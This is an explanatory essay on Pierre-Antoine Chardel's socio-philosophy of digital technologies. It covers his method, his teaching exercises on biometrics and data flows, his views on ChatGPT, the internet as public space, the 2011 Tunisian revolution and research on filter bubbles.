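# Pierre-Antoine Chardel's Socio-philosophy of Digital Technologies: method, imaginaries, public space and democratic control

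## The book, its author and the method of socio-philosophy

Pierre-Antoine Chardel (born 1971) is a French philosopher and sociologist who studies how digital technology affects people's sense of who they are and their life together. He is a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, a public management school south of Paris. He calls his approach socio-philosophy, meaning philosophical questioning done in close contact with field studies and other work in the social sciences. He published a short book on it, *Socio-philosophie des technologies numériques*, in 2022.

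Chardel wants to combine the philosopher's question of whether a way of living is good with the sociologist's knowledge of who lives that way and where. These tasks are commonly divided between the disciplines. Philosophers have often written about "technology" as if it were one thing with one effect, while sociologists have studied how particular people use particular machines but have mostly been reluctant to judge the result.

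### Career and earlier books

Chardel took master's degrees in philosophy (1995) and history (1996), according to his *CV in English*. In 2000 he completed a doctorate in philosophy and social sciences at both the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school, and Laval University in Quebec. France's national council for universities has since qualified him for professorships in philosophy, in sociology and in the history and theory of science, according to his profile at the Sciences Po médialab. Each discipline has its own assessors in France, so his qualification in sociology is some evidence that sociologists regard him as more than a philosopher from outside their field.

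He is also a permanent researcher at the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique, which EHESS shares with the national research centre CNRS, according to his author page at the online journal Philosophy World Democracy. In 2013 he co-founded Values and Policies of Personal Information, a research chair on personal data at Institut Mines-Télécom. Since October 2017 he has run an EHESS seminar on the "socio-philosophy of the present time" with Valérie Charolles, a philosopher who works on how numbers and economics shape the contemporary world.

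His books show where the interest came from. The first relevant one, published in 2013, was a study of Zygmunt Bauman, the sociologist of "liquid" modernity, in which jobs, ties and institutions no longer stay stable for long. A volume on security policy and digital surveillance followed in 2014. In 2016 he published *Datalogie*, edited with the designer Olaf Avenati, which Éditions Loco presents as a collection by graphic designers, philosophers, sociologists and others. *L'empire du signal* (2020) is about screens and speed. The reviewer for Revue Politique read it as a call for more vigilance towards digital technology and for practice in the slower arts of writing, reading and deciphering signs. Most recently, he and Virginie Martin brought together authors from several disciplines on social networks in *Vertigineux réseaux* (2025).

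### The 2022 book and its thesis

Presses des Mines published *Socio-philosophie des technologies numériques*, subtitled *éthique, société, organisations*, on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book is part of the series "Libres opinions" (free opinions). It has 147 pages, the last nine of which are bibliography, and its afterword is an interview with the philosopher Andrew Feenberg.

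According to the publisher's summary, digital technology has given people fluid communication, access to information and freer speech, but their attention is increasingly captured and their lives are increasingly monitored. Chardel proposes to examine both sides closely and to look for the conditions under which the technology could spread in a more ethically sustainable way than it does today.

Chardel's thesis concerns free will, responsibility and autonomy. He keeps all three values but wants readers to understand them as "existential experiences in their own right" and no longer as abstract principles. The phrase had appeared in the publicity for *L'empire du signal*, where it described the small screens of everyday life, before Chardel applied it to these values in 2022.

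Autonomy illustrates the difference. As a principle, it belongs to every adult, and a law can protect it by requiring consent. As an experience, it is something a person exercises, well or badly, in a particular setting. The same woman may compare three insurance offers carefully on Sunday and click through consent banners on Monday to reach a bus timetable. If autonomy varies in this way, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a given technology supports it. Someone has to observe people using it, so the thesis already calls for the sociological half of the method.

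People can feel free while someone else is steering them, so the experience of autonomy looks like a poor test of whether they have it. Chardel acknowledges this problem in *Réseaux sociaux* (2017), where he recalls two posters. One warned passers-by that reading it might put them in a police file. The other, in translation, read "We yell about EDVIGE, but we're all on Facebook!" EDVIGE was a police intelligence database that the French government created in 2008 and withdrew the same year after protests. Chardel found it paradoxical that people praised the autonomy that networks and phones gave them more than ever, while also raising more alarms than ever about the tracking of their movements and messages.

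The thesis holds if "experience" means practice rather than feeling. The summary partly supports this reading, since it ties the three values to a variety of technical, scientific and artistic skills. On this reading, a person who doesn't know why a feed shows one post and hides another lacks some autonomy, even if she feels free while scrolling. It also explains why education recurs in Chardel's work. In *Mieux vivre avec le numérique* (2023), he argues that people can learn to live with digital technology more democratically and with better knowledge of it, and that this requires teaching that crosses disciplines and covers how the systems work.

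Chardel describes his project as a socio-philosophy of "hypermodern" times. The term, which the French philosopher Gilles Lipovetsky did much to popularize, describes the present as an intensified form of modernity that is faster, more individualistic and always connected.

Feenberg, the partner in the closing interview, is an American philosopher (born 1943) who holds a research chair in the philosophy of technology at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver. He studied under Herbert Marcuse, and de Matos Alves, in *La philosophie critique de la technique d'Andrew Feenberg*, therefore counts him an heir of the Frankfurt School, the German tradition of social criticism that joined philosophy to social research. Two of his terms are useful for reading Chardel. A "technical code" is a set of social interests that designers have built into a technology, so that those interests come to look like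 technical necessity. "Democratic rationalisation" is the reverse, when users and other affected people force changes on a design from below. If Feenberg is right that designs embody values, then studying a device closely in use already means studying values, an assumption on which socio-philosophy roughly depends.

Chardel and Feenberg's connection was already several years old by 2022. The research blog Celluloid reported that LASCO, a laboratory Chardel founded, helped organise the April 2014 event in Paris at which Feenberg presented a French translation of his *Between Reason and Experience*. Chardel and the researcher Armen Khatchatourov later interviewed Feenberg for the review *Esprit*. In the interview, *Capacités d'agir à l'ère numérique* (2020), Feenberg defended the internet as a place of resistance to technological capitalism.

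### The method, step by step

Chardel explained the method most plainly in a 2018 interview with Institut Mines-Télécom's magazine. I'MTech published the interview in English as *Sociology and philosophy combine to offer a better understanding of the digital metamorphosis*.

Chardel begins by placing a technology in the social, economic, political and industrial surroundings where people are deploying it, rather than treating it "simply as an object in itself". His example is artificial intelligence, which raises different issues in a chatbot than in a personal assistance robot. He does not develop the example, but an ethics of "AI" in general would miss most of the issues particular to each use. A company that puts a chatbot on its website has to worry about whether customers know they are talking to a machine and whether the answers are right. A robot that helps an old man out of bed touches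 his body, works in his home and may replace the only visitor he has that day.

Field studies come next. According to Chardel, contexts are "constantly redefining" how humans and machines interact, so a designer's intentions are a poor guide to what a device becomes. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do with it.

The philosopher waits until then to ask what kind of life all this produces in the medium and long term. Chardel asks whether a technology opens new "horizons of meaning", whether it enriches or weakens community life, and what future a technological society hopes for. These questions are very broad, and the earlier steps are meant to keep the answers grounded.

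The researcher also questions his own concepts. Chardel asks what a right to privacy or secrecy can still mean when people willingly help make their activities visible. The programme of the EHESS seminar, VP-IP Chair's *Seminar Socio-philosophy of the present time* (2021), widens this questioning. Chardel and Charolles want to re-examine the main categories of "Greco-Western" philosophy, question the ethnocentrism behind them, and think about the present without building a system.

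This last ambition is hard to reconcile with the book. Observation can show how people live with a technology, but not that one way of living is better than another. Chardel needs a standard for that judgement, and the 2022 summary offers free will, responsibility and autonomy. Yet these are thoroughly Greco-Western categories. He could reply that this is why he treats them as experiences, because people may exercise autonomy quite differently in Osaka and in Lyon, and a researcher can find out how. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if the research is good enough to tell a different form of autonomy from a lack of it.

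### Burn-out, robots and the memory of dictatorship

Chardel's first example in the interview is burn-out, which he sees as a sign of a world of "constant mobilization" where people must always be reachable and ready to respond. Digital exchanges make burn-out worse when people use them uncritically, and he compares the mind to a natural resource that users can exhaust. He had already written on working life in *Subjectivation et technologies numériques dans l'organisation hypermoderne* (2017), a chapter in a collection on work and the self. He also thinks time pressure explains why criticism is so rare. In *Understanding our digital environment is the very condition of our freedom*, he told Ouishare that taking the time to understand a system conflicts with the speed at which companies and states roll it out.

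This is plausible as an interpretation of our time, but the interview doesn't provide enough evidence to support it as a causal claim. Burn-out can also come from heavy workloads, bad managers and too little say over one's own tasks, any of which could exhaust a nurse who never opens her email at home. A field study could separate these causes, for instance by comparing similar teams with different rules on after-hours messages.

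His cultural comparisons raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Chardel contrasts attitudes to privacy in the former East Germany, where the secret police kept files on vast numbers of citizens, with those in North America, which has no totalitarian past. He also contrasts Western views of robots with Japanese ones, which he connects to Buddhist and Shinto traditions in which objects can have a soul.

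He cites no survey for either contrast, as is normal in a magazine interview, so they remain hypotheses. Each contrast includes two claims, that attitudes differ and that history or religion explains the difference. A poll that found warmer feelings towards robots in Japan would support the first claim but would not establish the second, because Japan's large robotics industry and its decades of friendly robots in comics and television could also explain the result. A better test of the religious explanation would compare Japanese people with and without those religious habits.

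For the German case, comparing people in the former East and West would be more useful than comparing Germans with North Americans. Both groups of Germans now live under the same privacy law, so a lasting difference between them would point more clearly to the influence of the dictatorship. The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970, which complicates Chardel's account a little, although West Germans also had the memory of Nazism.

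Differences within a country can also be large, and a contrast between "the West" and "Japan" averages over them. Chardel's chair commissioned the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie to survey French people about their data. Institut Mines-Télécom (2024) reported marked differences between generations in how people manage their identity and data online.

How much this matters depends on what the comparisons are for. Chardel introduces them as a way of "decentering" a European reader who takes local worries for universal ones. That purpose requires only that some people somewhere see a robot as a companion rather than a threat. A ministry using the comparisons to decide where to put care robots would need to know how many people see robots this way, who they are, and why.

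### Metamorphosis, the self and its traces

Chardel uses the term "digital metamorphosis" for the way digital technology changes how people form their identities and live together. He prefers it to more neutral words such as "deployment" because he sees people as working on themselves, accepting constant reinvention and approaching it creatively. Philosophers call this work subjectivation, the process by which a person becomes a self through relations with others and with their surroundings. In Chardel's account, people used to build a self on fairly stable criteria and now build it on opportunities, which digital networks have multiplied. Someone may be a sober professional on one network, a joker on a second and anonymous on a third, and each presentation has some effect on who that person becomes.

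A second tendency works against this. Digital systems store almost everything, and Chardel argues that this "hyper-memory" tends to fix how others see a person. A woman of thirty can use digital technology to reinvent herself, but it also keeps what she posted at sixteen. This leads to his central question of whether people can be reduced to the data they produce.

He clearly means the answer to be no, and his chapter in Khatchatourov's *Les identités numériques en tension* (2019) suggests why. It treats identity as a matter of both constraint and recognition, and has a section on "narrative identities". In philosophy, this term refers to the idea that a self is partly a story that the person tells and revises. A location record can show that a man went to a hospital every day in March, but not whether he was ill, visiting his mother or repairing the lifts, and it leaves him no room to say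 what that month meant to him.

In that form, though, the question is too easy, because hardly anyone at a bank or a welfare office believes that a person is just a file. The harder problem arises when they act as if it were so because the file is easier to consult than the person. Chardel comes closer to this problem when he discusses transparency. He borrows Michel Foucault's description of modern man as a "confessing animal" and extends it to societies in which somebody could track every activity. This leads him to the right to be forgotten, meaning a person's right to have old information about them removed, and to a more general need for secrecy. If people need room to revise their stories about themselves, secrecy is useful even to those who have done nothing wrong.

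### Whose fieldwork?

Chardel asks for field studies, but in the texts above he rarely reports one of his own. He recommends them in the 2018 interview but describes none. His article on social networks starts from two posters he happened to see, which is a good observation but not a study. The long list of his publications kept by TIB, the German national library of science and technology, includes essays on Jacques Derrida, Emmanuel Levinas and Bauman, and several short pieces against a contact-tracing app. None of the titles mentions a survey or an ethnography, although titles are only a rough guide to content.

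The empirical side seems to come mostly from colleagues. At the seminar session on surveillance in December 2020, Chardel and Charolles gave the floor to a specialist in public law and an economist who works on security. In practice, socio-philosophy looks more like an ongoing conversation between disciplines than one researcher doing two jobs. That is probably more realistic, but it leaves the philosopher dependent on what other people chose to measure.

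The Médiamétrie survey found that French people had become less willing to share their personal data and felt they had little control over it. This is close to what Chardel's thesis would predict, since the law grants consent in principle but people experience little of it. But a poll cannot show when a person gives up on reading the terms, or what would have helped. Someone would have to sit with people while they deal with their own data to find that out, and Chardel comes closest to doing so in the exercises he sets his students.

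## How people picture digital technology: two teaching exercises and ChatGPT

Most people who use a phone have never seen a data centre or read a line of code, so they picture digital technology mainly through other people's images and stories. Social scientists call a society's shared images, stories and expectations of this kind an imaginary. Chardel thinks imaginaries matter because they affect which technologies people accept without question.

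Chardel told Ouishare that people always encounter a technology together with discourses that "support and legitimise it". His example is the case for surveillance everywhere in the name of security. A town council that puts up cameras also tells residents what the cameras are for, and residents tend to judge the cameras by that account. If Chardel is right, people can't judge a device without also examining what is said about it.

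He calls some of these stories "mythical" and thinks they hide machines that "ultimately only produce and process information". He doesn't say which myths he means, but the phrase "artificial intelligence", discussed in a 2025 essay in La Vie des idées, is a good candidate. The essay draws on Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of science, who thought that scientists had used such metaphors legitimately in their models before advertisers took them over. He thought the metaphors then served to hide decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. For example, a man who believes that "the algorithm" turned down his loan may not ask which manager set the threshold.

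Critics of technology have their own stock of images, and Chardel adds to it. He recalls a 1947 film, *La télévision, œil de demain*, adapted from a text by the novelist René Barjavel, which showed people permanently absorbed in portable televisions. Chardel credits Barjavel with foreseeing the connected phone fifty years early. He may be right, but anyone with that film in mind will assume that all the passengers looking at their phones on a tram are captive to them, even though some are reading novels.

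### A face being measured

When Chardel talks to students about biometrics, the identification of people by their bodily features, most of them don't react. But a photograph of an anthropometric measurement, which records the dimensions and shape of someone's face, produces "something like unease". He thinks the photograph makes the person look like a thing. Because it is concrete, it also prompts some critical awareness that the word "biometrics" does not.

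He uses the contrast to show that the students' indifference comes from abstraction, not from considered approval. This is plausible, because a student can unlock her phone with her face dozens of times a day without anything prompting her to object.

In France, though, photographs of this kind recall Alphonse Bertillon, the Paris police official who measured suspects in the 1880s. Current face recognition software instead turns an image into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list. So the students may have been reacting to the history of policing, and the picture that disturbed them may describe today's technology less accurately than the dull word did. An advertisement in which a laughing woman unlocks her phone would presumably have reassured them. Chardel's contrast suggests that pictures change how people respond, but it doesn't show which picture represents the technology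 fairly.

### Watching data leave

The other exercise came out of Chardel's work with Olaf Avenati of ESAD Reims, an art and design school. ESAD Reims ran a joint teaching programme with Chardel's business school and the engineering school Télécom SudParis, in which some students designed a tool to show in real time which companies were exploiting their data. Chardel wanted to give digital traces a "material and visual thickness" because he thinks people cannot judge clearly what they cannot see. He also hoped to strip the machines of their aura.

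Avenati and Chardel's 288-page book *Datalogie* pursued the same idea, with 80 colour illustrations and work by engineering and design students. The questions Éditions Loco lists for the book include how data become information, what kinds of signs could make data tangible, and whether design can help "re-humanize" digital practices.

The students' tool has one clear advantage over the photograph, since it showed people something about their own data at that moment. But such a tool can usually detect only that a device is sending something to a recipient such as an advertising company. It can't follow the data onto the company's servers, where staff may combine them with other records or sell them. It therefore reveals the collection of data much better than their exploitation, which is Chardel's real concern.

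The students who built the tool probably learned more than anyone who only looked at it. They had to decide what counts as exploiting data, and whether a harmless crash report should appear in the same colour as an advertising tracker. Chardel partly concedes this when he says that the reader's work is what matters, as with a text, and never the visualisation itself. He quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that a text always awaits its reader.

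Both cases are a teacher's observations, not measured results. Chardel mentions no student numbers, comparison group or follow-up. His observations give some support to the claim that concrete images provoke a reaction, but they cannot show that the students understood more or later behaved differently. One of these effects can easily occur without the others. For example, a display that showed people thirty companies at work but offered no way to stop any of them might only deepen the sense of lost control that Médiamétrie found. A teacher could find out more by giving one class the photograph and another a plain diagram of how software compares faces, then checking a month later who can explain the system and who has changed a setting.

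### Who speaks for whom

Chardel wants people to see what happens to their data because he thinks their free will depends on it. He has two arguments for this.

Chardel first argues that data are always partial constructions. The French word for data, *données*, literally means "given", but he prefers the sociologist Bruno Latour's word, "obtained". Suppose a woman leaves her phone in the kitchen and spends the day walking in the hills. Her step counter will record almost no exercise. Somebody chose to measure exercise by counting steps with a phone, and the figure makes sense only to a person who knows that. Chardel calls the attitude that takes data for reality "positivist or reductionist".

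Chardel also argues that digital systems increasingly speak in people's place. For example, a facial recognition system can identify a passer-by at a distance before she says anything. He says this infantilises people in the literal sense, since the Latin *infans* means someone who does not speak.

More complete data would answer the worry about partial constructions. But they would make the loss of speech worse, because the better a company can predict what a customer wants, the less reason it has to ask her. The argument about speech therefore holds even if the data improve, but it needs limits. An unconscious patient benefits when doctors can consult his medical record, and few travellers feel infantilised by an automatic passport gate. The objectionable systems seem to be those that give people no chance to contradict how they are represented.

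Chardel's idea of freedom here is close to that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. In this view, people are free to the extent that they can evaluate the causes of their actions. Digital systems are now among those causes, so Chardel concludes that learning to decipher them is "undoubtedly the very condition of our freedom today".

One difficulty is that people can know exactly how an app keeps them scrolling and still scroll until two in the morning. Spinoza addressed this problem in the *Ethics*, where he argued that only a stronger emotion can overcome an emotion, and that true knowledge does not do so merely by being true. Chardel doesn't mention this argument in the interview, but it would help him by explaining why he wants unsettling photographs and works of art as well as clear explanations.

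### Reading screens

Chardel's main remedy is a culture of commentary. He says French pupils learn to analyse texts from secondary school onwards, but nobody teaches them to analyse images and data flows in the same way. He thinks citizenship requires this skill as well as freedom of expression.

The idea goes back to *L'empire du signal*, where Chardel contrasts signals with signs. The reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire explains that signals work through codes and instant reactions, while signs take time to interpret. For example, a buzzing phone is a signal, while a letter from a friend is full of signs. The philosopher Ménissier (2024) included "empire du signal" on a lecture slide of new concepts for AI and data technologies, beside better-known ones such as Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism".

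Fiction needs interpreting too, and Chardel mentions the film *Her* and the television series *Black Mirror*. He doesn't analyse either, but a class could. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with an operating system with a warm human voice, and the film barely shows the company that sells it. Pupils who read the film as closely as a novel could ask why the company is almost absent, which is close to Canguilhem's question about hidden decision-makers. *Black Mirror* mostly imagines technology going wrong, so pupils might ask which of its disasters depend on the device and which on the people using it.

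The comparison with literature works less well for social networks. A class can discuss a poem because everyone has the same text, but a personalised feed gives each pupil a different page. The feed also doesn't show the rules that order it, so pupils can't work them out through literary skill alone. Chardel seems aware of this, since he wants engineers, computer scientists, designers and artists to examine digital environments together.

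He also recommends solitude, in Hannah Arendt's sense of a state that people choose and can use creatively, rather than isolation they suffer. He argues that nobody can think for themselves without some silence and disconnection. This is sensible advice for a student or a professor, but a delivery rider who gets his next job through an app can't follow it without losing money. For him, chosen solitude depends first on his working conditions and then on his habits.

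Art completes the remedy because it "awakens without prescribing". Chardel also thinks working with artists shows young engineers that they can play with technology and need not treat it only as an instrument. The photograph of the measured face fits the ideal of not prescribing rather badly, since a teacher who picks a picture because it makes students uneasy is already partly prescribing.

### ChatGPT and generative AI

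In *L'empire du signal*, published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Chardel argued that people had delegated "knowing how to read" and "knowing how to write" to machines, according to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire reviewer. He also feared that machine criteria were crushing the meaning of words and spreading into the way people write and think. These concerns are easier to take seriously now that anyone can ask a chatbot for a finished essay. In 2020 they could have seemed like an overreaction to autocorrect and hurried emails.

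Chardel's first publication on ChatGPT was *ChatGPT, Socrate et moi* (Avenati, Chardel and colleagues, 2023), a three-page article in the April 2023 issue of the review *Esprit*. He and Avenati wrote it with the philosopher Elsa Godart, the internet anthropologist Éric Guichard and the literary scholar Mara Magda Maftei. Because the article is so short and has five authors, it is a poor basis for attributing any particular view to Chardel.

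TIB lists three talks that Chardel gave on AI in 2024. The title of one, on research and teaching, refers to "hermeneutic" challenges (challenges to interpretation) alongside ethical and societal ones. He had already spoken on the ethics of AI in 2020, so his interest in the subject predates ChatGPT.

Chardel is most direct about AI in *The eroded trust of the flow society*, an essay for OVE, Austria's electrotechnical association. He writes that AI systems are "tending to impoverish the very exercise of our free will". He comes nearest to explaining how when he refers to "proletarianisation", the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's term for the loss of knowledge and skills. Applied to ChatGPT, the argument would be that a manager who has a chatbot draft every difficult letter will gradually lose the ability to write one, and perhaps the habit of working out what he thinks. This could well happen,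 but Chardel offers no evidence that it does. Most of his essay is about data collection and recommendation algorithms, and he extends the conclusion to AI in general.

His remedies have the same origin. He recommends data visualisation, systems users can understand, the work of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, and regulation such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. The students' tool would still be useful for a chatbot, which also sends its users' words to a company. But a map of data flows can't show why the chatbot wrote one sentence rather than another, which even the engineers who trained it can't fully explain.

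ChatGPT also makes it harder to defend Chardel's earlier remark that machines only produce and process information. He meant the remark to deflate myths, and it relies on a contrast between how a machine appears and what it really is. The philosophers Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question that contrast and argue that the chatbot can be understood without it. Chardel's own view of reading gives him reason to agree with them. If every text is incomplete until someone reads it, a paragraph from ChatGPT can mean something to its reader whatever went on inside the machine. Saying that machines "only" produce and process information also doesn't settle how capable they are. Canguilhem deflates the myth by asking who makes the decisions, which avoids these problems because people can ask that without first agreeing on what the machine really is.

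*Vertigineux réseaux*, Chardel's 2025 collection with Virginie Martin, grew out of a meeting in Versailles in November 2022 and has less about AI than its publication date suggests. The series editors Denis, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) bring up ChatGPT in their prologue, *Réseaux et tuyaux*, and warn that Grok 2, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, makes manipulation and fake news easier. Chardel's own chapter, written with Jessica Yi Yan Wong, is about protest networks.

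In their foreword, Chardel and Martin mostly ask questions. One is whether anxious talk about platforms and AI is justified or amounts to a "moral panic". Another is whether machines and their codes are formatting human thought, or whether such constraints might encourage creativity, as arbitrary, self-imposed rules did for the French writers' group Oulipo. In their introduction, they reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines how people will use it.

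Chardel repeats the question about formatted thought in his OVE essay, but leaves out Oulipo and calls the danger a "cold technicism". In the foreword, he and Martin asked whether real power now lies with those who control the networks or with those who can build tools to decipher them. In the essay, he answers that power seems to have shifted towards the decipherers. This is hard to believe, and he notes in the same sentence that the companies that own social networks decide what people can see. His students had built a tool of this kind. It could show them which companies were exploiting their data, but it gave them no power to make those companies stop.

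## The internet as a public space: Tunisia in 2011 and personalised feeds

The companies that Chardel's students could watch but not stop also own many of the online spaces where people now argue about politics. Chardel discusses what this means for democracy in an article for *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* (*Revue Politique*), probably from June 2021. The journal held a round table on 8 June 2021 to launch an issue on new public spaces. The article reuses parts of *L'empire du signal* (2020), and Chardel had already published a chapter on the subject, *Les métamorphoses de l'espace public à l'ère du numérique*, in 2013.

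### From the café to the shopping centre

Chardel defines public space as the space between civil society and the state. He traces the idea to modern Europe, where such spaces were supposed to counter the power of monarchs, and to an ideal he finds in Immanuel Kant at the end of the eighteenth century. His examples are the village square and the cafés where people of different classes mixed and political movements began. Chardel goes back to Kant, though the usual reference today is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as the political scientist Pierre Musso told Revue Politique.

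Kant's idea of public reason doesn't fit the cafés very well. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, people use their reason publicly when they write as scholars for a world of readers, most of whom they will never meet. By that standard, a blog post is closer to the ideal than a conversation in a café. Chardel can therefore use the cafés, but not Kant, to support the value of meeting face to face, on which much of his later argument depends.

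According to Chardel, radio and television gave public debate a much larger audience but also impoverished it, because they became places for manipulating people's feelings. With digital networks, people have many sources instead of a single channel, and each person can send, receive and pass on information. People can also take part in politics across borders, which loosens the old tie between citizenship and living in a territory.

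He still hesitates to call the internet a public space, partly because governments can watch and censor it. In China, for example, dissidents may speak online until the authorities silence them. He also thinks that people who cannot see each other feel less responsible for what they say and less likely to face consequences, so online debate stirs up impulsive outbursts and "sad passions", Spinoza's term for emotions such as hatred that reduce a person's power to act. He instead calls the internet "une espèce d'espace", a kind of space. The phrase echoes the title of a book by the novelist Georges Perec and sounds slightly dismissive in French.

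His third reason is commercial. Chardel compares social networks to shopping centres, where the owners constantly solicit people's attention and watch what they do. The comparison is a good one because teenagers do meet their friends in a shopping centre, but its owners design the place to sell things and can ask a protester to leave.

Feenberg prefers to compare the internet to a pavement. In a 2012 interview with Chardel for *Esprit*, he said that the internet should be analysed as a public space and that comparing it with newspapers was reductive. Chardel quotes this with approval, but adds that the internet is not a public space like any other. Feenberg developed the idea in "The Internet in Question", a chapter in Foshay's *The Digital Nexus* (2016). Chardel knew the argument, because he co-edited a 2015 volume on public space that contains a French version, according to Simon Fraser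 University's listing.

The chapter is partly a reply to Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist who argues that social media companies exploit their users' unpaid labour by selling the users to advertisers as an audience. Feenberg agrees that the companies make money from users but denies that the users are working for them. He compares advertisers to shopkeepers who pay rent on a busy street, and friends chatting outside a shop aren't its employees. To the complaint that most online talk is trivial, he replies that most talk on a pavement is trivial too, but nobody criticises the pavement for it because the talk isn't recorded.

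This argument is convincing about triviality but less so about control. Feenberg contrasts television companies, which decide what their audiences watch, with Facebook and Google, which in his account sell attention without controlling the content. But a company that ranks posts decides which of them each person is likely to see, and nothing similar happens to people talking on a pavement. Chardel's comparison with a shopping centre therefore fits a ranked feed better than Feenberg's comparison with a pavement, which suits forums and group chats. Most of Feenberg's examples are of that sort, such as two discussion groups he studied in 1995 for patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Patients have used such groups to inform themselves, help each other and influence health policy.

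### Tunisia and tactical paralysis

Chardel's hopeful example is the Tunisian revolution of 2011. He thinks it showed that digital networks had created new ways to speak and resist, and that power no longer belongs only to states but can reappear in the gaps between them. He does not describe the events, so the example needs more detail.

On 17 December 2010 a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in the town of Sidi Bouzid after officials confiscated his goods. Residents filmed the protests that followed and posted the videos on Facebook, and the television channel Al Jazeera broadcast them to many people who were not online. President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. A similar revolt had taken place in the mining region of Gafsa in 2008, when very few Tunisians used Facebook. The police sealed off the area, and much of the country heard little about it. The comparison is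 rough, but it supports Chardel's claim better than the 2011 revolution alone does.

The national trade union federation, the UGTT, also played a part in the uprising. It had offices across the country, and its regional branches called general strikes in the last days of the regime. The federation later helped broker a settlement between the political parties, for which it shared the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize.

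Chardel takes his second point from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whose book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is based largely on interviews and her own observation of protests. Tufekci describes a "tactical freeze", which Chardel calls "paralysie tactique". Before the internet, organisers needed months to bring a huge crowd together, and they learned to make decisions and settle disputes as they worked. Online organisers can fill a square in days without having learned these skills. When the government then offers talks or changes its tactics, nobody has the authority to respond. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, for example, the protesters disagreed about who could speak for them.

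Chardel attributes the difficulty to a lack of leaders. Tufekci's explanation is broader, since a movement could have a famous spokesman and still have no way of making decisions. Tunisia fits her account well. The protesters had Facebook, but the country also had a union that could call a strike and negotiate.

Later events in Tunisia fit another of Chardel's warnings, that the freeing of speech at certain moments isn't the same as the exercise of freedom. In July 2021, weeks after the journal's round table, President Kais Saied suspended the Tunisian parliament. A decree he issued in 2022 threatens people with years in prison for spreading "false news" online, and the authorities have used it against journalists and critics.

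Chardel also doubts that people who join a movement online out of anger will necessarily stay committed. The political theorist Jodi Dean goes further and argues that online participation replaces action, because people who sign a petition feel that they have acted. Feenberg asks for evidence that these people would otherwise have gone out into the streets. He doubts that anyone confuses signing a petition with the courage of the Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters. He concedes that a signature that requires no sacrifice carries less weight as testimony, but argues that it may encourage others to speak and make dissenters less lonely. This objection does not refute Chardel's more modest claim, because people may drift away from a cause even if joining it online did not replace other action.

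Feenberg has been hopeful about collective action for longer. He told Historical Materialism in *Praxis and Critical Theory* (2018) that "dystopian conclusions are premature". His favourite example is the Minitel, the French computer network of the 1980s. Its designers meant it to deliver information, but hackers added messaging, which millions of people took up. He argues in *The Internet and the End of Dystopia* (2017) that neither utopia nor dystopia describes the internet adequately, and that it has brought something new to the public sphere.

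Khatchatourov and Chardel tested this optimism in *Wait a minute, dystopia has not arrived yet*, the interview with Feenberg that closes their book *Digital Identities in Tension* (2019). The interview discusses the worry that the system increasingly isolates individuals, and the Uber drivers who have gone to court to be recognised as employees. The drivers are a useful example for Feenberg's side because some of them managed to act together even though an app assigns them work one by one. In March 2020, France's highest civil court ruled that one driver was an employee.

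The two philosophers also disagree about how much is new. In his preface to Khatchatourov's French edition of the book, Bernard Reber explains that Feenberg sees today's "society of control" as a continuation, by new means, of the conformism that Marcuse criticised. In Foshay's volume, Feenberg adds that cars, houses and sports still attach people to consumer society more than online communication does. Chardel thinks the change is more basic because the networks have altered how people encounter each other.

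### A world that fits like clothing

Chardel argues that platforms adapt information to each person's tastes, habits and social status. People then feel that they have everything within reach, make less effort to face anything outside their own world, and can be fully in the world "but without the others".

He takes his image for this from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about radio and television in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956). Anders described a wish to reduce the friction between oneself and the world until the world fits "like a garment". Chardel thinks filtering algorithms have brought people closer to such a fit than ever. In his interview with Ouishare, he also uses the image of an "informational jar" in which people, like fish in a bowl, keep meeting their own reflection. He thinks this harms them because people become themselves through contact with others who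 are different. He quotes Levinas's remark that "the other always bothers me", and argues that meeting others is valuable because of this discomfort.

But Anders was writing about broadcasting, which sent everyone the same programme. If a television viewer in 1956 already had a world that fitted like clothing, personalisation can't be the cause of that fit. Anders and Chardel both worry that a screen brings the world to people's sofas without any risk of confrontation, and this applies equally to a television newsreader and a personalised feed. *Pour une critique raisonnée de la technique et de l'internet* criticises this kind of borrowing more harshly, accusing some writers who raise the alarm about algorithms of knowing little about them and merely adapting Anders's idea to the internet.

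Chardel's own descriptions are also in tension. He says online spaces provoke hatred but also shelter people from anyone who might disturb them. In the Ouishare interview he borrows the phrase "emotional communism" from the philosopher Paul Virilio, who used it to mean huge audiences feeling the same thing at the same moment. This is almost the opposite of people being isolated in personalised feeds. The hatred and the shelter are compatible if people see their opponents online only as targets and never as people to talk with. In that case the problem is the quality of the contact, and showing people more opposing views would not solve it.

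### Are the bubbles real?

Chardel cites no measurements of what people see in their feeds. Researchers have since produced some good ones, mostly in the United States.

The largest study partly supports him. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used data on all active adult American users in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, 14.7% from the other side, and the rest from sources in between. But news made up less than 7% of what the median user saw. The researchers then cut like-minded content by about a third for three months in an experiment with 23,377 users. Users whose feeds were changed saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including dislike of the opposing party.

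Algorithms also seem to have less influence on what people see than Chardel supposes. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded the Google results and browsing of about a thousand volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. They found that people chose more partisan sources than Google showed them. Social scientists call this selective exposure, and newspaper readers practised it long before personalised feeds existed.

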